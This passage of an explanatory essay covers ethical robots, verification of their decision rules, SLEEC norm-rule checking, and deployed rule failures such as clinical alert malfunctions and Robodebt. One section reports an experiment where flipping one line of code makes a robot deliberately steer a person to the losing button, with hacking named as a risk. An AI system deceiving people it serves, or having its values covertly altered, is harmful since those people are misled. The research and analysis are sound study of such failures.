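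The setup also made rescue easier. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimeters per second, twice as fast as the robot playing the human, whereas a real person can easily outwalk the ethical robot.

Bremner and colleagues took some errors into account. Their robot follows Asimov's laws, and when several plans satisfy the laws equally well and the human is still far from danger, it picks the one with the longest wait at the meeting point, so that it can still arrive in time if its prediction is a little off. In a run without this rule, the simulator's walking times were wrong and the robot reached the human from the side. With the rule, the robot chose a later meeting point and was standing on the human's path in time. However, the rule also lets the human get closer to the danger before the robot steps in.

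### Changing the values with one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used the same kind of prediction to build a robot that helps a person win a game. The arena has two buttons. One wins a reward and the other brings a penalty. A second robot, playing the person, doesn't know which is which and walks toward one of them. The experimenters tell the ethical robot which button wins the reward at the start of each trial.

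About once a second, the ethical robot considers five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It infers where the human is going from her direction of travel. It also assumes that if it points to a button, she will believe it and go there. It then scores each predicted result with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where *d* is the final distance in meters from the losing button. Somebody standing on the losing button scores about 0.08, and somebody a meter away scores almost 1. The robot calculates one score for the human and one for itself.

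The ethical robot maximized the human's score. If she headed for the losing button, it pointed to the winning one and she changed course; otherwise it left her alone. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that combines the scores. When the robot maximized its own score, it became competitive and went to the winning button itself, sometimes blocking her way. When they put a minus sign in front of her score, the robot became aggressive and pointed her to the losing button.

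This change to the robot's values is deliberate, and its facts remain correct. The aggressive robot needs correct information about which button wins to mislead her reliably. In a factual error, the line of code would stay the same, but the experimenters would tell the robot the wrong button. They always told it the right one, but the formulas determine how the robot would act on a wrong answer.

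| Robot | Told correctly which button wins | Told wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Guides the human to the winning button | Guides her to the losing button |
| Competitive | Goes to the winning button itself | Goes to the losing button itself |
| Aggressive | Guides the human to the losing button | Guides her to the winning button |

The misinformed ethical robot does the same thing as the well-informed aggressive one. The human loses either way, and she can't tell from a single game whether someone has corrupted the robot's values or made an honest mistake about the buttons. She could find out by repeating the game with information known to be correct, because only the ethical robot would then help her. Reading the code would also reveal the minus sign, but not the false information.

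Vanderelst and Winfield worry about manufacturers who want to exploit their customers, users who choose bad settings, and above all hackers. They conclude that these risks raise "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into robots on which people's safety depends. In an earlier blog post, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2016) is more optimistic and argues that the benefits far outweigh the risks. He suggests that a robot should need a cryptographic ticket from a secure server before it can use its ethical functions. Such a ticket could help protect the line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed, but it would not protect the human from someone who gave the robot false information about the buttons without changing the code.

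### Separate reasoners for separate kinds of evidence

Simulation suits falls and collisions because a computer can calculate where bodies will go. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish whether an action threatens someone's freedom to choose. They think it might show privacy risks on social media, where one can model how information spreads, but probably not within a family or among a few health workers. A robot that has to handle many ethical concerns would therefore need several kinds of evidence, a problem they call "particularly under-explored".

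Dennis and Fisher propose giving each ethical concern its own *evidential reasoner*, a component that gathers and interprets evidence about that concern alone. A safety reasoner could run a simulation, while a privacy reasoner could consult rules about who may learn what. The robot's ordinary control program sends its options to an *ethical arbiter*, which collects the reasoners' reports in logical form, weighs them and returns a decision. They want the arbiter's program to consist of explicit rules so that people can read and verify it.

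A reasoner would sometimes have to ask people for background facts. In one example, a home-support robot finds that the homeowner smokes. People may smoke in their own homes, but the robot should first confirm that this person knows the dangers. Simulating the smoke would not reveal whether she does. If she knows them, the robot should leave her alone.

Suppose such a robot detects a thud in the bathroom. The safety reasoner reports a probable fall, the privacy reasoner reports that entering would be intrusive, and the arbiter ranks serious injury above privacy. The robot goes in and finds a man in the shower who has dropped a bottle of shampoo. The arbiter decided correctly given these reports, so the robot's maintainers should look at how the safety reasoner interprets sounds. If the reasoners and the arbiter were not separate, the maintainers might have been tempted to lower the priority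 of safety instead.

Separate reasoners can make the same mistake when they share a source of facts. If the safety and privacy reasoners both use the same faulty motion sensor, the safety reasoner may report that nobody in the bathroom needs help, and the privacy reasoner that nobody is there to disturb. The two reports agree, but they give the arbiter only one piece of evidence. A designer could have each reasoner list its sources. Dennis and Fisher leave open whether the reports should include certainty and severity, and they acknowledge that their architecture does not itself solve any of the challenges they identify.

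### Verifying the decision apart from the evidence

The separation makes model checking more practical, because the checker can try every report the decision-making component might receive and doesn't have to simulate the physical world. Bremner and colleagues checked the rules that compare their robot's plans this way. With two plans to compare, checking each of Asimov's laws took less than a minute and involved 1,192 states. With three plans, they stopped the first attempt after a week.

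Bremner and colleagues then set the model checker to assume that the comparisons are consistent. For example, if plan 1 is safer than plan 2 and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, then plan 1 is safer than plan 3. This ruled out many impossible cases, and each law took 64 to 76 hours to check. The assumption is reasonable for distances between objects. However, they warn that nothing guarantees that such assumptions are correct, and they suggest a monitor that reports when the real environment violates them.

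The proofs are about the danger the program has *calculated*. For the first law, they show that the robot never chooses a plan if it has calculated that the other plan is significantly safer for the human. If the simulator leaves out a hole, the calculation is wrong but the proof still holds. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can show "its actions are taken for the right reasons". The robot that blocks the firefighter meets this standard, because it acts on its prediction and follows its rules.

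Even the program's own behavior can be hard to describe correctly. An earlier attempt to verify the 2014 robot used a model with a five-by-five grid, and the probabilities it gave differed greatly from those in the experiments. The robot's ethical rules were mixed in with the rest of the program, so it was hard to extract an accurate model. Bremner and colleagues therefore separated the rules more cleanly and automated the translation into the model checker's language.

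They also added an "ethical black box", modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which logs positions, the plans considered, their scores and the reasoning behind each choice. After an accident, an investigator could compare the predicted path with the one the person took. The fault probably lies in the evidence if the paths differ; otherwise the investigator should look at the rules. This helps find an error that the proofs leave out, but only after an accident in which someone may have been hurt.

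### Rescue with an incomplete map

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study programs that depart from an assigned task for moral reasons. They describe acting in real time with incomplete knowledge as an open challenge. Their experiments compare principles and do not include a false map or deadline, but a reader can work out from the published rules what such an error would do.

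A simulated rescue vehicle must pick up one assigned victim, John, before a deadline and take him to safety. It may meet other victims on the way, and some areas are hazardous. The five programs handle this differently:

- The **amoral** agent goes for John and ignores everything else.
- The **utilitarian** agent also picks up other victims whenever this raises its utility score.
- The **deontic** agent goes for John but avoids hazard zones.
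- The **utilitarian-deontic** agent picks up others and avoids hazard zones.
- The **dutiful** agent does the same, but takes a detour only if it can still reach John in time.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each program on 1,000 random maps, first with a time penalty for entering a hazard cell and then without one. With the penalty, the deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81% of runs and the amoral agent in 73%. Without it, the deontic agent stayed at 81% and the amoral agent rose to 100%. Which agent is better for John therefore depends on one background fact, whether hazards slow the vehicle down. A team that got this fact wrong when testing both programs would choose the worse one for him.

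The dutiful agent reached its assigned victim as often as the deontic agent did, and it also saved others. Without the penalty, it rescued an average of 1.54 victims, while the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.36 and reached its assigned victim only 51% of the time.

The utilitarian agents abandon John partly because they don't look far enough ahead. Picking up a victim adds 50 points, each unit of time subtracts 1, and a death subtracts 100. Suppose another victim, Sheila, is four steps away. The program compares the present with the moment it picks her up, so the detour scores 50 − 4 = +46. If the delay causes John to die after that moment, the score doesn't include the 100-point penalty.

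The dutiful agent's extra check fixes this, provided its map is right. Suppose John's deadline is 45 time units and 15 have passed. Going straight to him would take 21 more, so the vehicle would arrive at 36. Picking up Sheila first would take 4 and going on to John another 25, so it would arrive at 44, and the program accepts the detour. But if the second leg crosses a hazard cell that is missing from the map, the vehicle loses 5 units and arrives at 49, after John has died. This happens even though the program followed all its rules based on the map it had.

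A safety margin would help, much like the early arrival that Bremner and colleagues built into their robot. If the program had required five spare units before any detour, it would have gone straight to John. But whoever sets the margin has to guess how wrong the map might be. The hazard zones in these tests are four cells wide, so driving straight across one that is missing from the map would use 20 extra units, more than a margin of five would cover.

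## Rules written by lawyers, ethicists and clinicians

In most of the systems described so far, engineers wrote the rules. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that lawyers, ethicists, carers, health practitioners and future users write them together with the developers. These are called SLEEC rules, because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. They read almost like English, and a computer can check them for contradictions and omissions. Researchers have counted the defects in 233 such rules, and their counts are among the few figures on how often people make mistakes when they write norms for machines.

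### From principles to rules

Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It also has to monitor their well-being, and a smart watch on the user's wrist detects falls. The people writing its rules go through five stages:

1. They list the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy, autonomy and preventing harm. They draw on moral philosophy, the law, professional codes and local customs.
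2. They link each principle to something the robot can sense or do, and write a simple rule.
3. They ask users and experts what could go wrong with the rule.
4. They look for concerns that pull in different directions.
5. They add exceptions, then return to stage 3 until nobody raises a new concern.

Under one resulting rule, the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If an undressed user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates this rule into three "if … then" statements of ordinary logic. This makes it easy to find out which facts matter, such as that distress makes no difference when the user is dressed.

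Factual assumptions enter at stage 2. A robot can't sense autonomy, so people choose a proxy that it can sense. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, choose one for a robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the user doesn't agree to a call for help, the robot doesn't call. This assumes that a user who hasn't agreed has decided against the call, which is false if the user is unconscious.

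### A rule for falls

With slightly simpler names, their basic rule for falls is:

```
when PersonOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes
```

Names that start with a capital letter stand for events. Names that start with a small letter stand for measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the person agrees to a call. The word "unless" adds an exception, which *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2025) calls a "defeater". If several exceptions apply, the last one counts. With two exceptions, the rule becomes:

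```
when PersonOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes
  unless (not personAgrees) then not CallSupport within 4 minutes
  unless (not personResponds) then CallSupport within 4 minutes
```

If Ruth falls and refuses help, the robot must not call anyone for four minutes, but if she is unconscious, it must call within four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues' original version lacked the exception for unconsciousness, so the robot was not allowed to call for an unconscious person during those four minutes and did not have to call afterwards. They fixed this by limiting the ban to people who respond, which has the same effect as the exception here.

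The rule can also conflict with one that requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose Ruth falls at 10:00 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at 10:01. The robot must call by 10:03, but the ban lasts until 10:04. Calinescu and colleagues therefore shorten the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to call.

This doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose Ruth trips and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, and the robot still hasn't called. It has 30 seconds left to call, but the ban lasts 60. A robot that puts off the call can face this conflict however short the ban is. A safer rule would say that the ban doesn't apply during a fire. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in the software that enforces the rules, but the written rule doesn't mention that priority.

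The rules also don't require the robot to check the exceptions again after it first applies them. Suppose Ruth is awake when the robot finds her on the floor and applies the exceptions, but she refuses help at 10:00 and loses consciousness at 10:10. A new rule could require the robot to call within two minutes if a person on the floor stops responding. But if Ruth lost consciousness within two minutes of refusing, that rule would conflict with a four-minute ban, so the new rule would need the shorter ban.

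### How a solver finds defects

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) automate such checks in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. They use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a situation in which every statement in a set is true. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic, adds one more statement, and uses the solver to look for a sequence of events that fits them all.

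| Defect | Statement added to the rules | Sign of the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable conflict | The event that triggers this rule occurs | No sequence fits |
| Redundant rule | The robot breaks this rule but keeps all the others | No sequence fits |
| Over-restriction | The robot does something it is meant to do | No sequence fits |
| Insufficient coverage | Something bad happens | A sequence fits |

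In one example of over-restriction, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although its designers want it to stay for 30.

Conflicts that arise only in some situations, like the one with the smoke alarm, require a more complicated search. The solver looks for a history in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can no longer obey a rule that has just come into force. This method can miss conflicts that develop through a longer chain of rules.

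Before the solver can check for over-restriction and insufficient coverage, people must write down what the robot should be able to do and what must never happen. The solver therefore won't check for a case that nobody thought of.

### Defects in 233 rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested the tool on rules for nine systems, including a care robot, a hospital triage system and a system for protecting forests. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in small groups and wrote 15 to 39 rules for each system. Each group reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before the tool checked them. The tool's check took less than a minute per system.

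| Defect | Number found |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable conflict | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Insufficient coverage | 38 |

These add up to 68 defects, or about 29 for every 100 rules. The total is approximate, because the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for a set of 233 rules. The rule writers also dismissed six warnings about coverage as false alarms. Some of these decisions took a lot of discussion, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health, a question no solver can settle.

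The manual reviews missed the conflicts, which isn't surprising. Each conflict depended on only two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures, so it would appear only in quite specific circumstances.

The groups made 87 changes to the rules to repair the defects. They added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted 9 and made 6 mergers. They also added 15 events or measures that a system has to detect or do correctly, so repairing the logic can create new opportunities for factual error.

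The defect counts show what careful people overlook rather than how many mistakes a first draft contains, because several of the systems already existed and their developers had fixed many problems earlier. The rule writers also co-authored the paper, though they did not help develop the method.

A smaller experiment gives some idea of how many conflicts and redundancies a first draft can contain. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, had a lawyer and a doctor write rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. The two followed a systematic process but had no solver, and their 57 rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, who didn't use that process, wrote 19 rules for a phone app for lung patients, with no conflicts or redundancies. But their rules covered fewer of the system's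 capabilities, so the lack of conflicts doesn't show that they did a better job.

Some mistakes were much simpler. Kolyakov and colleagues report that users of an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC misspelled names or forgot to define events, and often had to guess what was wrong. The new version points out such errors and leaves irrelevant measures out of its explanations of conflicts. All four people in a test resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one, although they worked on different rule sets each time.

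### Words without meaning

The solver treats the names in the rules as labels with no meaning. In an example from Feng, Marsso and colleagues, one rule requires the system to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person would notice that the system can't do both, but the solver finds no conflict until somebody adds the fact that muting and warning exclude each other.

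A language model suggested 103 such relations for the nine systems, and a majority of the human reviewers accepted 53 of them. With these added, the solver found 13 defects in the rules that the earlier check had not found: seven redundancies and six unavoidable conflicts.

Each relation is a background fact, so it can be false or become outdated. For the hospital triage system, the reviewers accepted that meeting a user is the same as meeting a patient, because only patients use the system. If the hospital later lets relatives check patients in, this will no longer be true, but the solver would still apply the rules about meeting a patient to those relatives.

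### Consistent rules, false facts

The rules for Ruth's robot can pass every check and still contain wrong time limits, because the solver compares the limits only with each other. If somebody had typed 40 minutes for falls and 20 for smoke alarms, instead of 4 and 2, the solver would have found the same conflict between the two rules. Even after they repaired that conflict, the solver could not have detected that 40 minutes is a long time to lie on the floor with a broken hip, so a doctor has to check that number.

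The four minutes also start when the robot detects Ruth on the floor, not when she falls. If it is in the kitchen and doesn't find her until half an hour after the fall, it can call at 34 minutes and still obey the rule.

Checking the robot's design against its rules has the same limit. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot delays its response to a fall while it fetches ingredients for a meal. A model checker returns a sequence in which the robot makes the call five minutes after detecting the fall, one minute too late.

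A measure can be wrong as well. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could check whether a person is responsive by asking "Are you okay?" and using machine learning to detect a response. Suppose Ruth is unconscious with the television on, and the robot mistakes an actor's voice for hers. It records that she responds and has not agreed to a call, so the rule forbids calling for help. If the measure were false, the rule would require the call. A designer who tried both values would learn that this measure needs especially thorough testing, preferably in a noisy room.

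### Degrees of distress

Words like "undressed" and "highly distressed" are hard to turn into measures because they have no sharp boundary. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose handling them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. A *membership function* converts a measurement into a degree of truth. The verdict can depend heavily on who chooses these functions and what numbers they pick.

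The user chooses how much each item of clothing counts towards being dressed. In the paper's example, a top is worth 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8, a dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1. She counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8. A shirt and trousers make 0.9, and a second shirt adds nothing. It seems right to leave this to her, since she knows best what she is comfortable wearing with the curtains open.

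The printed algorithm doesn't quite match this description. Read literally, it stops before it adds the shirt, so a person in a shirt and trousers counts as undressed. If she also wears socks, the algorithm runs for one more step, adds the shirt and counts her as dressed. This is probably a slip, and a test with a few ordinary outfits would catch it.

Assadi and Inverardi chose the functions for distress themselves. The robot calculates how far the user's blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature each count as low, medium or high, and how far her age counts as young, middle-aged or old. A table assigns each combination a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The final score is the average of these levels, weighted by how well each combination fits the user. If an undressed user asks for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them only if her score is above 0.6. In the one example the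 paper reports, the score is 0.635, so a cut-off of 0.65 would have reversed the decision.

The heart-rate ranges look doubtful because they seem better suited to exercise than to distress. For a 40-year-old, anything from 90 to 153 beats per minute counts as medium, and only a rate above 180 counts fully as high, which is also the maximum heart rate given by a common formula, 220 minus age. Someone that age lying in bed in a panic with a pulse of 150 would have a "medium" heart rate. The calculation would produce no contradiction, and the robot might well leave the curtains closed.

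Even with better ranges, these readings may be a poor measure of distress. A fever raises body temperature and pulse even in someone who is calm. Townsend and colleagues suggest that their robot could detect distress from speech and facial expressions instead. One robot could therefore classify a crying woman with normal blood pressure as highly distressed while the other does not, although both follow the same rule about curtains. Assadi and Inverardi report no test with users. A simple test would be to compare the score with how distressed people say they feel.

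## Deployed rules whose factual premises failed: clinical alerts and Robodebt

Most of the systems described so far have run only in simulations, laboratories or worked examples, so there is little evidence of what happens to their facts over years of daily use. Hospitals and governments have relied on simpler, fixed rules for much longer. Nobody built these rules as ethical reasoners, and they contain no explicit moral principle, but they act on stored facts and affect people's health and income. Researchers and a public inquiry have investigated what happened when the facts were wrong.

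### Four faulty alerts at a Boston hospital

Clinical decision support systems check patients' electronic records against a set of rules and show doctors an alert when a rule applies. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing each faulty period with normal ones.

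| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | 9,774 alerts missing | 3 years 3 months | A demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | A graph of daily alert counts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Complaints from users |
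| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | An outside service reported that no drugs were antiplatelets | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Complaints from users |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* reports that more than a quarter of the patients who started the drug and had follow-up tests developed a thyroid disorder within 18 months. The Boston hospital wanted patients on amiodarone tested every year, so its alert reminded doctors when someone had taken the drug for at least a year and had gone a year without a thyroid test. The rule identified these patients by the drug's internal code, which was 40. In November 2009 the code changed to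 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records and still triggered alerts, but patients who started it later did not. Nothing looked wrong for the first year, because the rule covered only people who had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert to outsiders, and it failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed the alert the next day.

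This discovery led the researchers to graph the daily counts for all 201 active alerts, and the one for lead testing stood out. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule never applied. About two years later, someone removed the conditions and the alert started firing again. Staff had recorded neither change in their manual log, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

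The two malfunctions that produced extra alerts were much easier to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts recommending a mammogram and a cervical smear.

Missing facts can either prevent a rule from firing or make it fire when it shouldn't. The thyroid rule applied only to patients recorded as taking amiodarone, so without the right code for the drug, no alert appeared. The heart rule applied to patients who were *not* taking an antiplatelet drug. When the outside service returned an empty list of such drugs, the system treated every patient as not taking one and recommended them to people who already were. Both rules rely on the closed-world assumption, so a designer can predict the effect of a gap by checking whether the missing fact comes after a "not" in the rule.

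Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had one at least once a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, but ongoing testing had revealed them at only nine. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The officers were volunteers from a mailing list, so those who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer.

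### How many alerts are faulty

Estimates of how common such failures are depend heavily on how researchers look for them. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of alert counts for 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. An expert picked out 21 suspicious changes. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team couldn't explain the other nine. No user or analyst had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions. From these figures, the team expects a hospital with more than 200 alerts to find one or two malfunctions a year.

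Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, found a much higher rate at the hospital network that includes Brigham and Women's. Doctors there can type a reason when they dismiss an alert, and the researchers read a sample of these comments for every rule that had at least ten. The comments included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". Of the network's 282 active rules, 62 were broken and 13 more did not account for important information in the patient's chart, for a total of 27%.

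One of the broken rules warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium. If a blood sample was damaged, the laboratory entered the word "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and the rule treated this as a low result. After the network corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

The two studies differ partly because Aaron and colleagues counted a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic. Their method of reading comments can also find a rule that has been wrong since its first day, whereas a graph of alert counts shows only changes. But nobody can comment on an alert that never appears, so this method wouldn't have uncovered the missing lead tests. They rightly call their 27% a lower bound.

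Both methods can be partly automated. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how many of each rule's comments contained irritated words or punctuation, and 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random ranking. Kassakian and colleagues tried standard statistical tests on the alert counts. Where the tests could be applied, they caught 18 of the 19 changes the expert had spotted by eye, but they also flagged 44 other rules, so someone would have to investigate all 62.

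In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American health care organizations. In 33 cases alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and in 18 they failed to appear when they should have. The rest showed the wrong text or slowed the system down. Users reported 37 of the malfunctions. Missing alerts are probably underrepresented, because users mostly report what they see. At one hospital, a tool that checked whether scans were appropriate went from over 1,000 alerts a day to none for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected the drop.

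*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*, published in October 2025, describes eight malfunctions in a single new alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The researchers were monitoring the alert closely as part of a trial, and most hospitals can't monitor every rule they use that closely.

### Rules that go out of date

Of the 68 malfunctions, 31 affected rules that had worked at first. These failures often start with a reasonable change elsewhere. In Oregon, one alert reminded staff to record the height of cancer patients, since many chemotherapy doses depend on it. The rule applied to a particular department in the computer system, and the alerts stopped when the hospital discontinued that department. Another Oregon alert, for flu vaccination, had to be switched on by hand each autumn, and in two seasons nobody did.

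A rule can also become wrong because its list of facts updates correctly. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert shown to doctors when a smoker was not taking any drug to help them quit. The alert's list of these drugs included varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet for smokers. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database added the spray, and the alert's list automatically included it. Smokers prescribed the spray were then counted as taking a drug to help them quit, so their doctors saw no alert. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

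A date on the record would help with Ruth's old allergy, but not here, because the list was up to date. The false premise was that anyone who takes varenicline is trying to stop smoking. That had been a safe assumption for 15 years, and probably nobody had thought of it as an assumption. The researchers recommend notifying the people who maintain the rules whenever a drug becomes available in a new form.

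A deployed rule can fail even when neither the rule nor its data has changed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to dismiss it much more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent edits. Interviews pointed to several causes, including that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time.

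Tests can go out of date along with the rules. Suppose the Boston hospital had checked its thyroid alert every night on a test patient created in 2008. That record would have contained the old code, 40, so the alert would have passed every test while real patients went without reminders. To catch the problem, someone would have had to create a new test patient from the current drug list and backdate the prescription by a year.

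### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. The benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these covered longer periods, typically a whole year. To compare the two, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the scheme could calculate a debt.

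Suppose Mia earns A$13,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, when she truthfully reports no income. The tax office's record shows only her total for the year.

| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income on benefits that Mia reports | not on benefits | $0 |
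| Average income per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent unreported income | none | $6,500 |

If the benefit were $600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, an income of $500 would reduce it by $200. (The real income tests were more complicated.) Mia received the full $600 for 13 fortnights, so the calculation gives a debt of 13 × $200 = $2,600, although she owes nothing.

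The false premise is that Mia earned the same amount every fortnight. The $13,000 is correct, her reports are true, and the arithmetic is right. Checking the averages against the tax record wouldn't reveal the error, because 26 × $500 is $13,000. A solver that checks for contradictions between rules wouldn't flag the averaging either.

The deletion test shows that the problem is the premise about even earnings. Without it, the annual figure doesn't determine any particular debt. If Mia earned all the money before she claimed benefits, she owes nothing. If she earned it in equal amounts while on benefits and reported none of it, she owes 13 × $450 = $5,850. The $2,600 lies between these figures, but nothing in the tax record supports it over another amount. The only way to find out what she owes is to get her payslips or ask her employer.

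Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady job all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report on averaging for the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits often don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' work follows the academic year rather than the tax year. So the premise was least reliable for the kind of people the scheme was checking.

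### The burden of proof

A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask questions. Under Robodebt, the department put those questions to the benefit recipient, often about work done years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't document their pay for each fortnight, the department could use their average pay as if it were evidence of what they had earned in each one. The government was legally required to establish the debt, but in effect recipients had to disprove it.

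As with the closed-world assumption about unrecorded allergies, the system treated the average as correct if no payslip on file contradicted it. But a payslip might be missing because the employer had closed, the person had moved house, or the letter had gone to an old address. People with many short jobs were the most likely to have uneven incomes and had the most payslips to find.

Shortly before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 letters a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Officials were unlikely to check that many carefully. The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. Some went without food, and some died by suicide.

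### Warnings, appeals and compensation

Commissioner Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, whose *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, a financial regulator. Holmes writes that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

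Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, people inside the government knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. The report also examines checks that, in the commission's words, "did not or could not" stop the scheme from continuing, including government lawyers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard appeals about benefits.

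The tribunal had ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income alone didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were normally public, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. Each ruling corrected one person's debt but left the false premise in place. Someone debugging a knowledge base would instead use the first confirmed error to find the faulty rule and recheck every verdict that depended on it.

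The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* credits the eventual remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. When the government retreated in 2019, it still planned to use averaging as one part of the assessment, alongside other "proof points". In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Compensation is not yet complete. The first settlement included $112 million but didn't account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On June 23, 2026, a Federal Court judge approved an additional settlement of $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, or $3,800 each on average. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before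 the end of 2026. In September, parliament passed a law to exempt them from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without the exemption, compensation for a false claim about people's income could have counted as income and reduced their benefits. The class action's funder has also appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

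### Missing alerts and false debts

At the Boston hospital, silent failures lasted for years, while false alarms brought complaints almost at once. The people accused under Robodebt also knew that something was wrong as soon as they opened the letter, but they had no power to correct it, so the scheme lasted for four years.

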